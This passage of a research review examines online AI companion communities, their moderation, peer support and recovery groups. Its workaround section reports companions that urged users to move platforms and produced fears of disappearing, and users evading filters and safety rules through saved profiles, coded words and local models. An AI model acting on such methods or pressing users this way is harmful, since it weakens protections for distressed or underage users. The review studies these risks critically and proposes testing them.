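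There is still some scepticism. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote one member who regularly asks a companion about the code behind its answers and writes that this transparency "keeps me grounded".

An informal norm reinforces the written rule. *Mine Is Really Alive* (Shapiro, 2025) reports that in communities that celebrate these relationships, people who call their AI lovers "real" are seen as going too far. The blogger metmerthe observes that, because of Rule 8, members seldom say outright that AI is conscious, but they very often write that a partner knows them, listens and cares. One member described a companion as having to choose between being Claude and being "my husband who is AI". Counting only explicit claims of sentience would therefore probably underestimate how many members believe in it.

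### Communities with different rules

Members of r/BeyondThePromptAI talk about a companion's "emergence" as real, and they involve companions in the forum's affairs. In July 2025, during a discussion of a guide for newcomers, one contributor submitted comments generated by two chatbots along with their own. One chatbot's comments advised users to treat a refusal as a boundary and to ask the companion about it. The contributor also proposed that the guide explain hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and warn against consulting chatbots about mental health or the law. These were one person's suggestions, but they show that someone can accept AI consciousness and still want safety advice.

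Researchers can see there what r/MyBoyfriendIsAI's rules hide, including what companions write about themselves and how members respond. The members there are just as self-selected, though.

In forums run by companies, staff decide which complaints stay up. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term companion users. One had taken problems to such forums and said that the lead developer suggested users had caused the unwanted behaviour themselves, and that the company deleted negative posts and blocked people who asked questions in good faith. Another participant left the companion app Nomi because its team "got really confrontational" with people who raised problems on Discord, a chat platform. These are users' accounts, without the companies' replies. If they are accurate, those forums would make the product look safer to later readers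 than its users had found it.

Volunteer moderators on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI restrict posting mainly to protect members from outsiders, while moderators employed by a company have a product to defend. Both kinds of moderation can make a forum's members seem happier than they are.

### Stigma and harassment

The harassment users face elsewhere shows why a community might keep outsiders from posting. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed posted a screenshot of a conversation with a companion and deleted it within two hours. By then, commenters had called the participant psychotic, and the participant had received death threats, rape threats and threats of doxxing (publishing someone's identity or address). The participant also knew a woman from a Discord server whom harassers had doxxed and who then received threatening letters by post.

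Most of the stigma described in interviews is less extreme. A therapist interviewed by Eom and colleagues said their own support group had called them "double-crazy". One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults, began to doubt whether their AI relationship was all right after reading comments claiming that people use AI because nobody loves them. Another thought the worst part was that "you can't tell anyone". A man with artist friends who strongly oppose AI tells them he does not use it.

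Harassment affects both where people talk and what they say. The participants Lee and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer private or invite-only forums because they felt more exposed to trolling in public ones. The researchers also used a program to score the emotional tone of the words in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI discussions. Posts reacting to outsiders used more negative, agitated, and assertive language than other posts, which suggests that members were fighting back as well as feeling hurt. The rule about reporting trolls is useful here because an angry reply gives trolls the attention they want.

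Stigma may also help explain the sentience ban. *Digital Companionship* (2025) links stigma both to users hiding their attachments and to their reluctance to attribute sentience or rights to a chatbot. A forum full of claims that chatbots are alive would be easy to mock, so members who want outsiders to take their relationships seriously have a reason to keep such claims off it. The moderators do not mention reputation in their stated reasons, so this is a guess.

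Believers can face hostility even among people interested in AI. One of Lee and colleagues' participants described "two camps", one that thinks a companion only reflects what the user puts in and another that thinks there may be something more. Another participant said that people who raise "emergent behaviour" on Reddit are often told they are mentally ill. It is unclear whether those replies come from outsiders or from other companion users. Shapiro writes that r/MyBoyfriendIsAI splintered repeatedly, amid death threats and accusations of mental illness.

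Eom and colleagues argue that stigma cuts users off from open discussion that could help them judge their experiences critically, leaving them more dependent on platforms and peer communities whose limitations they already recognise. A closed forum protects its members from abuse, but it also excludes some ordinary disagreement they might have learned from.

### Where engaged members came from

Coppolillo and Ferrara studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI by looking at where else its members post. They selected the roughly 3,000 people with more than five posts or comments there between August 2024 and September 2025, and collected more than 67,000 of their submissions across Reddit since January 2023. They drew a link from one subreddit to another whenever a member posted in the first before ever posting in the second. The resulting map has 2,048 subreddits and 27,527 links.

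Of the direct paths into r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 14.3% came from r/AIGirlfriend, 7.5% from r/aiArt, 6.7% from r/ChatGPT and 6.6% from r/ArtificialSentience. These percentages cannot be shares of members, because the study counts 21,434 occurrences of the path from r/AIGirlfriend alone, about seven times the number of people in it. The safest conclusion is that many engaged members had already posted about AI elsewhere.

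The researchers also sorted the subreddits by subject: 29.2% concerned AI companionship, 25.6% pornography, 22.8% general discussion and 22.4% gaming. A subreddit where one member posted once counts as much as r/ChatGPT, so these percentages don't measure the share of members' posts in each category.

A program that infers gender from writing style classified about 63% of the members as female. The researchers used the results to label each subreddit by its majority gender, and the labels matched an existing dataset only 67% of the time. A female majority is plausible, and 11 of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed were women, but the exact share is uncertain.

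Coppolillo and Ferrara wanted to study exposure to harmful content, but they measured the toxicity of posts, which a program scored from 0 to 1. The subreddits averaged about 0.08. They also looked at sequences in which a member posted in one forum, then r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, then another. In 89% of these, the member's posts stayed low in toxicity throughout. Toxicity was higher before the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI post in 7%, in that post itself in 3%, and afterwards in 2%. These results do not contradict the interviews, because a member who writes politely could still receive threats every day.

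Nearly 16% of the members had posted in at least one of 16 forums about gender, from r/AskMen to r/MensRights. These members wrote more toxic posts than a random sample of the others, both on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and elsewhere. But even their posts were less toxic on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI than anywhere else. Perhaps people are kinder where they feel welcome, or perhaps moderators had already deleted the worst posts. Most of the subreddits with the highest toxicity scores were sexual, so the program may also have mistaken some explicit language for hostility.

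### A companion with a mission

Claiming that a companion has awakened, chosen you and given you a mission is very different from asking whether machines could ever be conscious, but Rule 8 covers both. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) distinguishes degrees of belief that a chatbot is sentient. At one level, a person is certain that it is, trusts it over other people and withdraws from those who laugh. At a more dangerous level, the person is ready to act, perhaps by making a major life decision on the chatbot's supposed instructions or by planning to "free" it. The seriousness of a post about a mission therefore depends on what the mission is, which the moderators may not know.

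The argument for removing the post is that other members are at risk too. Some may have companions that already claim to be conscious, as chatbots often did in the logs of delusional spirals. Supportive replies could strengthen the writer's belief and encourage readers to look for their own mission, while hostile replies would humiliate someone who may be ill.

Moderators of r/accelerate, a forum for enthusiasts of AI progress, have gone further and banned users. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that the moderators had quietly removed over 100 users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, or had created or become a god. One moderator wrote that language models reinforce "unstable and narcissistic personalities". The moderators' observations are weak evidence that the bans protected anyone. They justified the bans partly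 by concern for unwell users, but added to the stigma by calling the people they banned "schizoposters".

The argument against removing a post is that its writer may go to a forum where people will agree. In Coppolillo and Ferrara's map, 14.5% of the direct paths out of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI led to one such forum, r/ArtificialSentience, and 5.2% led to another, r/BeyondThePromptAI. But the most common destination was r/ChatGPT, at 26.3%, and some members had posted in r/ArtificialSentience before they posted in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. The map records only the order of first posts, not whether moderators had removed anything or whether a member's beliefs grew stronger afterwards.

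Some evidence suggests that contact with other users can help. Pang and colleagues found that it brought in outside perspectives, which partly offset the closed loop between a person and a chatbot. One of their interviewees, an active contributor on rednote, deliberately reached out to users who had become shut off in their "AI bubbles". These interviews do not show whether such contact would help someone who believes they have a mission. To learn how removing posts affects members, researchers would need to compare members whose posts moderators removed with similar members whose posts stayed up. Moderators' logs could make that comparison possible.

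Hiding the post from the public seems reasonable for now, because it could plausibly harm other readers and they lose little by not seeing it. Banning the writer is harder to defend, because it cuts them off from the people best placed to ask privately what the mission is and whether anyone could get hurt. Automatic removal has a similar problem, since software could delete the post before a moderator reads it. A forum that uses Rules Hub to enforce a sentience ban would do better to have it flag posts for review.

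## Peer support and its limits

Peer support is help that people give each other from shared experience, without professional training or a professional's duty of care. Moderators go beyond enforcing rules and begin to offer it when they hide a worrying post and then write to its author to ask what is happening. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) describes how members of support groups both give and receive help. Members benefit from telling their own stories, feeling understood and comparing themselves with others in the same position. Some groups have an expert leader, but companion communities mostly rely on volunteers.

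A therapist has training, assesses the client and may have to act if the client is in danger, whereas a forum member can log off halfway through a conversation. Peer support can also include disagreement. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It answered that retreating protected her from getting hurt and was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust the companion more and asked for its judgement more often. A peer who regretted giving up on things might have given her a less pleasant but more useful answer.

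An AI companion can offer comfort at any hour, but it has never been through the same trouble as the user and needs no help in return. Peers are slower and less reliable. They also sometimes disagree with the user, which can help someone whose companion has flattered them for months.

### What members do for each other

Much of the support on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is simple hospitality. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that experienced members wrote detailed tutorials for newcomers. They also found a weekly picture thread with the assurance "No explanations required, no polish needed."

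Members also explain technical faults. A user who gets a cold or scripted reply can easily take it personally. "My AI husband rejected me for the first time," one member of the forum wrote. Another member who knows the company has just changed the model or added a filter can offer a less painful explanation.

Arelí Rocha, a doctoral student at the Annenberg School for Communication, studied several years of conversations on r/replika. Reissman reports Rocha's findings in *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* After Luka removed erotic roleplay in 2023, companions began answering some messages with corporate-sounding scripts, and many users decided that a filter was overwriting what their Replika really wanted to say. They advised each other to be "gentle" with their companions and to reassure them that the scripts were "not their fault".

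The first part of this advice is reasonable, because a company can change a chatbot's replies without the user having done anything wrong. The second part treats the companion as a person the company is silencing. That may soften the rejection, but it also gives the user someone to stay loyal to, which could make leaving harder.

The forum's moderators also posted mental health resources. Posting a crisis line takes no clinical skill and directs people to trained help, but it only works for readers who are willing to call.

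### Recovery forums

People who want to stop using an AI companion may get little sympathy in a forum for its fans. Nathan, a teenager in 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups*, deleted Character.AI in November 2023, after a sleepover where he had wanted to slip away from his friends to talk to the bots. He looked on Reddit for people like himself, but found users criticising those who had deleted their accounts. He wondered whether he was "just misunderstanding things".

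Aspen Deguzman founded r/Character_AI_Recovery that same year, after staying up late using chatbots and neglecting schoolwork. By mid-2025 the forum had more than 800 members and two moderators, and Deguzman, then 18, was still trying to cut down. David, a 40-year-old web developer, created the smaller r/AI_Addiction after a therapist dismissed his concerns. He told 404 Media that he might manage a week or two without chatbots, "and then it's like a light switch gets flipped". Founders like these understand what members are going through, but a small group could lose its moderator to a relapse.

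On r/ChatbotAddiction, members report their progress in a weekly "check-up" thread. Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, an existing support group, now welcomes people who say they have an AI addiction. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AI addiction, and some doubt that it exists.

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) draws on 2,428 posts written between 2023 and 2025 on r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. Posts on r/AIDangers are mostly about what AI might do to society, including human extinction. The researchers used language models to help identify 14 themes and assign each post to one of them, then sorted the themes into five groups.

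| Group | Share of posts | Themes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation difficulties | 38.6% | Addiction and dependency (14.9%); relapse, recovery and support (12.9%); coping strategies (6.1%); mental-health harms and harmful outputs (4.7%) |
| Social influence and risk amplification | 20.6% | Economic and social disruption (8.6%); moderation and resources (8.4%); misinformation and deepfakes (3.6%) |
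| Technical risk and psychological recovery | 15.9% | Ethics and policy (7.5%); technical safety (6.1%); platform failures (2.3%) |
| Autonomy and sense of control | 14.0% | Alignment and existential risk (12.3%); privacy and account control (1.7%) |
| Sensemaking and meaning-making | 11.0% | Philosophical framing (6.8%); creative and cultural posts (4.1%) |

The paper calls these shares of all posts, but the underlying counts add up to only 1,185, slightly less than half the collection. The shares also combine two very different forums, and the paper does not give separate figures for each. Relapse and recovery presumably make up much more than 12.9% of posts on r/ChatbotAddiction, because few people would discuss them on a forum about extinction.

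The posts describe how people become dependent and try to stop. One user exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot during a lonely period, then felt rejected and quit when an update made it more distant. Another deleted AI and social media apps and was gradually rebuilding a routine of exercise, schoolwork and seeing people. A program that scored the emotions in posts found more sadness and disgust in the self-regulation group than in any other, while fear was concentrated in posts about control and technical risk. Zhu and colleagues analysed posts but not replies, so their study shows what members ask for but not what help they get.

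*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* offers some evidence on which methods work. It distinguishes users absorbed in fictional worlds ("escapist roleplay") from those emotionally attached to a chatbot as if it were a person. Roleplay users described hobbies or substitutes such as drawing, gaming and writing stories as helpful in 18 of the 19 Reddit entries about them. Making real connections helped in all four cases of attachment to a companion and in none of the three roleplay cases. These numbers are tiny, but the pattern makes sense, since people who miss a companion need human contact, whereas roleplay users may need another source of stories.

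Peer support was not among the four most common strategies in that study, and *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* does not list it among the reasons for cutting down. In 18 of the 318 posts, or 5.7%, teenagers said they used Character.AI less once they had new friends, a relationship or other priorities. In another 17, they said they left because the app had become too censored. Forum advice may still have helped some of them, since a person who renews an old friendship at a forum member's suggestion may credit only the friendship for the change.

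Relapse is a common subject. It appeared in 22.8% of the 197 entries that reported symptoms in the study of addiction types, and in 4.7% of the teenagers' posts. Both studies counted posts by people at every stage, so these figures don't measure how many quitters relapse. One teenager had deleted the app "countless times" and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. Another user dreamed of relapsing and woke up thinking they had broken their streak.

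Companies can make relapse more likely. Character.AI's account-deletion screen warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared", and a member of Deguzman's forum complained of constant emails written as messages from characters. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a woman who no longer felt she needed her companion told it she was leaving, and its farewell "made me second-guess everything". A recovery forum can at least warn members to expect such messages.

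### Support groups for people coming out of delusions

Etienne Brisson began the Human Line Project by messaging about 25 people on Reddit in a week. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), about ten replied, and six of their stories involved a death or hospitalisation. The support group now meets on Discord and has grown to around 200 members.

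Two of the group's moderators have had delusions themselves. ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had invented mathematics capable of breaking encryption. James, from upstate New York, spent $900 on a computer because he believed a chatbot was sentient and wanted to free it from OpenAI. He now values the group's calls because people push back and don't answer instantly. The moderators tell members that the group does not replace professional therapy.

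*Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, by Harrison Dupré, reports that early on, people still in the middle of a delusion sometimes joined the support group and posted long, often AI-generated messages about their delusion, or argued that their fantasies were true. Moderators now meet applicants on a video call first. New members then write an introduction, and reading other people's introductions can show them how alike their stories are. When someone goes back to the chatbot, moderators follow up and make clear that the person can return to the group. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes video meetings four times a week and a Discord server with members online around the clock, where someone tempted to open a chatbot at three in the morning can talk to a person instead.

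Relatives often need different support than former users do. A person who has just recovered may want to talk through the delusion in detail and may still speak of the chatbot with reverence, which can be unbearable for someone whose spouse or child is still delusional. The group therefore gives relatives their own channel and calls, and also holds a weekly call open to everyone. Dex, a moderator whose marriage ended after his wife came to believe she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, finds it painful but useful to hear former users describe how important the chatbot made them feel. James told Michigan Public that hearing from families showed him where his own delusion could have led.

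Dex also supported a mother by text while her son, who was using methamphetamine and had become absorbed in ChatGPT, screamed and threw things downstairs. On some of those nights she texted suicide hotlines too. Dex could keep her company, but he didn't have the training that hotline responders have.

The moderators have the most success with people who have already begun to doubt. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that spiritual and conspiratorial delusions are harder to break than scientific ones, because nobody can check them against a calculation. He gets as many emails from people who insist he was never deluded as from people asking for help.

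### The argument that communities make members safer

Peer support makes members safer if four steps succeed: members disclose risk, others recognise it, they respond well, and the response changes what happens. Each step depends on the one before, so if each worked 80% of the time, only about 41% of members in trouble would end up safer.

There is plenty of evidence that people disclose risk. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* drew on 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers, many of which described dependence, distress or neglected friendships. Deguzman thinks anonymity lets people confess without shame. But Nathan sought support by reading other people's posts, and forum members can't help someone who never posts. A person experiencing a delusion may also post constantly without mentioning any problem.

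Shared experience can make a problem easier to recognise. James's friends knew he was excited about an AI project but not how far it had gone, while James recognised himself within a few paragraphs of a newspaper article about Brooks. A man 404 Media interviewed felt that a friend who had made a supposed physics discovery with ChatGPT was talking like a cult member, but he had no name for what was wrong.

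Forum members don't always respond to AI's role in a poster's problem. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) examined an online health community where members described using AI to make sense of illness. Replies often addressed the medical or emotional concern and ignored the AI, even when the poster felt overwhelmed by its output. Companion forums are unlikely to overlook the chatbot, but where many members talk to a companion for hours every day, someone whose use has become harmful may not stand out.

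The best evidence on how people respond is *You Need to Drop the App* (Namvarpour, Mhetras et al., 2026), which examined 973 comment threads under 144 posts in which teenagers described relying too much on Character.AI. Most responses offered information or emotional support, though some were dismissive or mocking. Teenagers who described withdrawal or excessive use tended to get practical advice, while those who had relapsed more often got reassurance. That seems sensible, since someone who has relapsed probably already knows they should delete the app.

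A supportive reply can still be bad advice. A supporter might suggest deleting the app, but users who have tried to simply break the habit are about evenly divided on whether doing so helps. Namvarpour, Mhetras and Medina found in *Who is Responsible for Teens’ AI Companion Overreliance?* that commenters who discussed blame often placed it on parents and companies, which may relieve a teenager's shame without helping them stop. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help for online supporters, notes that peer support is not always effective and that members can find it hard to give. An untrained volunteer moderator may miss signs of suicidal intent, promise secrecy when someone is in danger, or take on more than they can bear.

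Kind replies can also reinforce dependence. Telling a member that panic at losing a companion is just what love feels like may ease their embarrassment but also remove a reason to cut down. Members can also influence each other without giving advice. One person in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' study began wearing a ring for a companion, perhaps because rings were "the topic of discussion for the day". This "escalated" into a second ring for another companion, and later a wedding in ChatGPT. None of that is necessarily harmful, but a forum can encourage the same kind of commitment in someone who is already dependent.

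The claim that peers' responses change outcomes has the least evidence. *From Dyads to Groups* cites research from other settings showing that peer support groups can improve wellbeing and coping. Moderators of the Human Line group say they have kept several people from having a breakdown, and some members credit the group with their recovery. These accounts are useful evidence, especially when someone describes what changed their mind. But people often seek help when they feel worst, and many would improve anyway. Those who already doubt their delusions are also the most likely to recover without the group. People the group didn't help may leave without telling anyone.

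Forum posts rarely show what happened to the poster afterward. In the study of 318 posts by teenagers, 268 of the 291 accounts contributed only one. Researchers could look for later posts by the same accounts, but someone who stopped posting might have recovered, relapsed or lost interest in Reddit.

### How to test the effect of joining

No study, including Yuan and colleagues' comparison of Replika users, has separated the effect of taking part in a forum from the effect of using a companion.

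A randomised trial could test whether recovery forums help people cut down their use of AI companions. Researchers would recruit several hundred adult users who want to cut down, using a survey company so that the participants were not all forum members already. Everyone would get the same written advice on quitting, and a random half would also get an invitation to a recovery forum and help with joining. For six months, the researchers would record time spent with chatbots from participants' phones and computers, and use questionnaires to measure loneliness, dependence and distress. They would need to follow up people who left the forum as carefully as those who stayed, and refer anyone in danger in either group to professional help.

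Both groups would start out using companions and get the same advice, so a lasting difference between them would most likely come from the forum. Some people would ignore the invitation, and others would find a forum on their own. Researchers can allow for this by dividing the difference in outcome by the difference in the share who joined. Suppose 50% of the invited group and 10% of the other group joined, and the invited group cut their daily use by eight minutes more on average. The estimated effect of joining would be a reduction of 8 ÷ 0.4, or 20 minutes a day, for people who joined because of the invitation. This assumes that the invitation affected use only through the forum.

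Online peer support can be tested in randomised trials. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) cites one by Yeo and colleagues (2023) of a digital peer-support platform for young adults. A relationship forum such as r/MyBoyfriendIsAI would need its own trial, because its members mostly want to keep their companions and the main concern is whether joining deepens dependence. If the forum had more applicants than its moderators could vet at once, the moderators could admit them in random order, and researchers could compare new members with those still waiting.

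The Human Line group could test whether fewer new members go back to the chatbot if a moderator checks in with them weekly. It would admit everyone as usual and randomly assign some new members the check-ins, on top of the help everyone gets. Making people wait to join would be wrong because the group supports people in a crisis.

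## Sharing ways around a product's restrictions

Members of companion communities also share workarounds, which are methods for getting a companion to behave as they want when the product prevents it. Defeating a safety rule is one of four kinds of workaround, and the word "jailbreaking" is best kept for that kind, though people often use it for all four.

| Practice | What the user does | What happens to the developer's safety measures |
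|---|---|---|
| Describing a character | Saves a profile that keeps the companion consistent | They normally still apply |
| Restoring a character after an update | Brings back its earlier style and memories | They still apply, though the old behaviour may be what the developer wanted to stop |
| Moving a character | Copies the profile and records to another service, or to a model on the user's own computer | They no longer apply, though another service may have its own |
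| Jailbreaking | Gets the chatbot to do something a safety rule forbids | At least one fails |

A single post can involve several of these, because they use the same tools. Users can write a saved profile to keep a companion's jokes consistent or to instruct the chatbot to ignore a ban on sexual content. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI sharing custom instructions and other files designed to get around ChatGPT's limits on emotional attachment. Whether that counts as jailbreaking depends on the limit. Lee and colleagues quote OpenAI's published rules, under which its models should not "proactively" escalate emotional closeness. An adult's request for an affectionate reply doesn't clearly conflict with that rule, but an instruction to declare love unprompted might.

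### How much advice members exchange

In the MIT sample from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 18.33% of posts fell under the ChatGPT theme, and 27.17% of those were about using the platform and getting around its limits. That is about 5% of the whole sample, or roughly 75 posts. The paper calls the 27.17% a share of all discussions, but the figures for the theme's four parts add up to 100%, which implies that it is a share of the theme. Another quarter of the theme concerned personalisation. One member designed a system to vary a companion's mood from one chat to the next.

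Lee and colleagues at the University of Toronto later used a program to sort 2,000 threads from the same forum by topic. Of these, 385 (19%) were about technical practices and advice, including 156 on comparing models and moving between platforms, 72 on memory and continuity, 46 on custom instructions, and 25 on local models and backups. Another 89 threads were about refusals and guardrails, the limits on what a chatbot will say. No topic was specifically about jailbreaks, but members may share those in private groups, or moderators may remove them.

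The older companion apps prompt similar discussions. *Technically Love* assigned 25.7% of its 3,292 posts, most of them from Replika and Character.AI forums, to a group about companies' rules, filters and moderation. Many of these posts asked for or recommended a platform with looser rules. Some posters had given up on a particular app but still wanted an AI romance.

Thread counts don't show how many readers try a method. In the Toronto team's survey of 43 people with AI companions, most preferred to stay on one platform, and the most common ways of shaping a companion were asking it to change or writing guidelines for it. Respondents tended to report doing more to steer their companion after joining an online community. The community may have taught them how, but some people probably join because they already have a problem to fix.

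### Care for a partner

The Toronto paper, which first appeared as *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, also draws on 13 interviews, which help explain why people go to so much trouble. Lee and colleagues compare maintaining a companion to how human couples keep shared memories, set boundaries and make allowances for each other. Participants kept long records outside the chatbot and removed outdated material. One had saved a companion's statement of who he was "in case I need to remind him".

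Participants mostly blamed the company when an update or guardrail changed their companion, much as Replika users blamed a filter in 2023. Survey respondents called their companions "censored" or "lobotomized", and three interviewees thought guardrails existed to protect companies from liability. Someone who sees it this way may think of a workaround as helping a partner speak freely. Some participants repeated familiar phrases to bring back the companion's old manner. Others replaced words that triggered refusals with innocent ones, which evades a filter even when the message is only affectionate.

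One participant refused to use jailbreaks because "to me, that's like trying to hack it". The objection seems to have been about respecting the companion, since it came up in a discussion of whether imposing instructions was moral. Yet the same person used an imagined setting to stop guardrails from interrupting. Users and developers can evidently disagree about which workarounds are acceptable. A warning about attacking a system would probably mean little to someone who believes they are looking after a partner. Explaining whom the rule protects might work better.

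Chatbots can add to the pressure. Several participants said their companions encouraged them to move to another platform, and some chatbots produced messages expressing panic or a fear of disappearing. A language model can easily generate such lines when it continues a love story in which one partner faces removal, but an attached user may find them hard to ignore.

### Moving to another service or a home computer

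Users often move a companion to another product because they are grieving after an update. Users quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) described their companions as portable. "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," one wrote, referring to a companion app. The Toronto interviewees had moved companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini and Le Chat, and in one case to a model running on the user's own computer. By contrast, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that users in the #keep4o campaign saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so they protested instead of moving it.

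Users in China faced the same choice around July 2026, when several large providers restricted or closed user-created companions as the country's new rules took effect. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 rednote posts from April to August 2026 and more than 3,400 comments and replies. (Yuan also led the study of Replika users.) Members shared export tools and tutorials, and one helped another sort and preserve a chat history. After moving, one user found that conversation was still natural and the old details were still available. Another said the companion had begun to mention events that never happened. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes users in this position as becoming "archivists, memory managers, and sometimes engineers" of their companions.

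Some users built their own interface to a company's model, but the company could still withdraw that model. Running a model locally gives users more control, because no company can change or remove the copy on their computer, but it requires suitable equipment and regular upkeep. When one rednote user recommended rebuilding a companion locally, another replied that they had no computer.

Privacy is another reason to move. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) found users discussing migration as a way to protect themselves, and one who refused to reveal their identity to a platform despite a strong attachment to it. A local model can keep intimate conversations off company servers, but copying years of chats into a little-known app gives a second company a record of them.

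### Effects on safety

Developers train models to be likely to refuse some requests and to suggest help in a crisis. They add further rules through standing instructions, and separate software can screen messages, estimate a user's age or pass a sensitive conversation to a more cautious model. Someone who moves to a local model keeps only the protection that comes from training, which the model's publisher may have weakened, and nobody monitors the conversation.

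Methods meant for romance could also weaken protection on the original service. A profile that tells the chatbot never to break character might keep it in character even when the user mentions suicide. Coded language that hides affection from a filter could also hide distress. Teenagers who find a method that adults posted for sexual role-play can use it just as easily.

These risks are plausible, but researchers have yet to measure them. They could collect profiles that members have shared publicly and run the same scripted conversations with and without each one. In some of the scripts, the user would seem suicidal or under 18. Clinicians could then rate the replies without knowing which profile was in use. This would put no real user at risk and would help developers block the dangerous methods while leaving harmless ones alone.

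Migration can also make a developer's figures look better than they should. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show heightened emotional attachment would fall if many of those users left for other services, even if none of them had become less attached.

Some workarounds may make users safer, such as a shared character profile that prevents unwanted sexual behavior the product should have prevented. In *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika reviews, 85 reviews (10.6%) described failed safety measures. Some users had chosen a non-romantic relationship and still received sexual advances. One writer in *Technically Love* asked for help with a character that had become sexually threatening, and wondered whether describing him as possessive had caused it.

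Developers can also learn which restrictions users find arbitrary from which methods spread. Another writer in the same study could have sex scenes with a companion one month but could not even kiss her neck the next. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement of GPT-4o, it acknowledged that ChatGPT gave "unnecessary refusals" and overly cautious or preachy responses. Still, a workaround's popularity shows only that people dislike a rule. A rule about self-harm could be unpopular and right, so developers need to consider what each method makes possible as well as how many people share it.

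### Personality controls, adult settings and age checks

According to OpenAI, by January 2026 ChatGPT users could choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. These personality settings let users make some of the changes they had been making with homemade profiles.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, originally planned to start in December. The company delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which engineers struggled to filter out. OpenAI wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, as The Star's *OpenAI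 shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) also reports. In September 2026 the feature still had no release date and the restrictions on erotic content remained, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Adults who want such content therefore still have a reason to use a jailbreak or move to another product.

By January 2026, OpenAI had introduced its main age check, software that predicts whether a user is under 18, in most markets. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% in internal testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week. At that rate, about 12 million of them would pass as adults. Adults misclassified as minors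 face restrictions, which gives them a new reason to look for workarounds.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has put users it identifies as under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens. This version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). It also has tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and explicit sexual content (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Teenagers don't need a workaround if these guardrails fail on their own. Test results published in October by the child safety group Common Sense Media showed that the promised guardrails were not working properly (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*), with failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

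There is no good evidence that any of these measures has reduced the use of workarounds. The Toronto study suggests that restrictions alone may not reduce it. Guardrails and model changes rarely ended participants' relationships, and technical advice took up a growing share of discussion on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI after GPT-5 came out. But Lee and colleagues finished collecting data in December 2025, before most of the measures described here. They also recruited mainly through companion communities, where people who gave up after meeting a restriction would be hard to find. OpenAI could test this better by first releasing a new control to a random half of adult accounts, then comparing how many in each half used known jailbreaks or stopped using the service.

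Users might accept age checks more readily if they got something in return. One rednote user told others that identity verification or a reasonable charge would have been fine if established relationships could continue. Users who won't identify themselves to any platform would still have a reason to leave.

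## Loss when a companion is changed or shut down

A user who leaves a service over an age check may also lose a companion. Discontinuation is any event that ends a companion relationship or changes it sharply. Users can cause it by deleting an app or gradually losing interest. Companies can cause it by closing a service, replacing the model, wiping the chat history or adding a restriction. It can also happen by accident, as when a payment fails or someone loses their phone. These examples come from *"Death" of a Chatbot*, by Rachel Poonsiriwong, Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok and Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab.

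When a service closes, the companion stops answering, and some users describe this as a death. A companion that used to flirt and now refuses can seem to have left them, even though the app still works. After a model update, a companion may keep its name, picture and shared past with the user but change its manner, which can feel like talking to a stranger who has the companion's memories.

Research on human identity suggests why users may feel they have lost a companion even when it keeps its memories. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people thought a change in someone's morality or personality disrupted that person's identity more than a loss of memories did. The same pattern appears in how people see loved ones with neurodegenerative diseases. If users judge chatbots similarly, an update that removes a companion's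 warmth would disrupt its identity more than one that erases shared memories.

### Replika in February 2023

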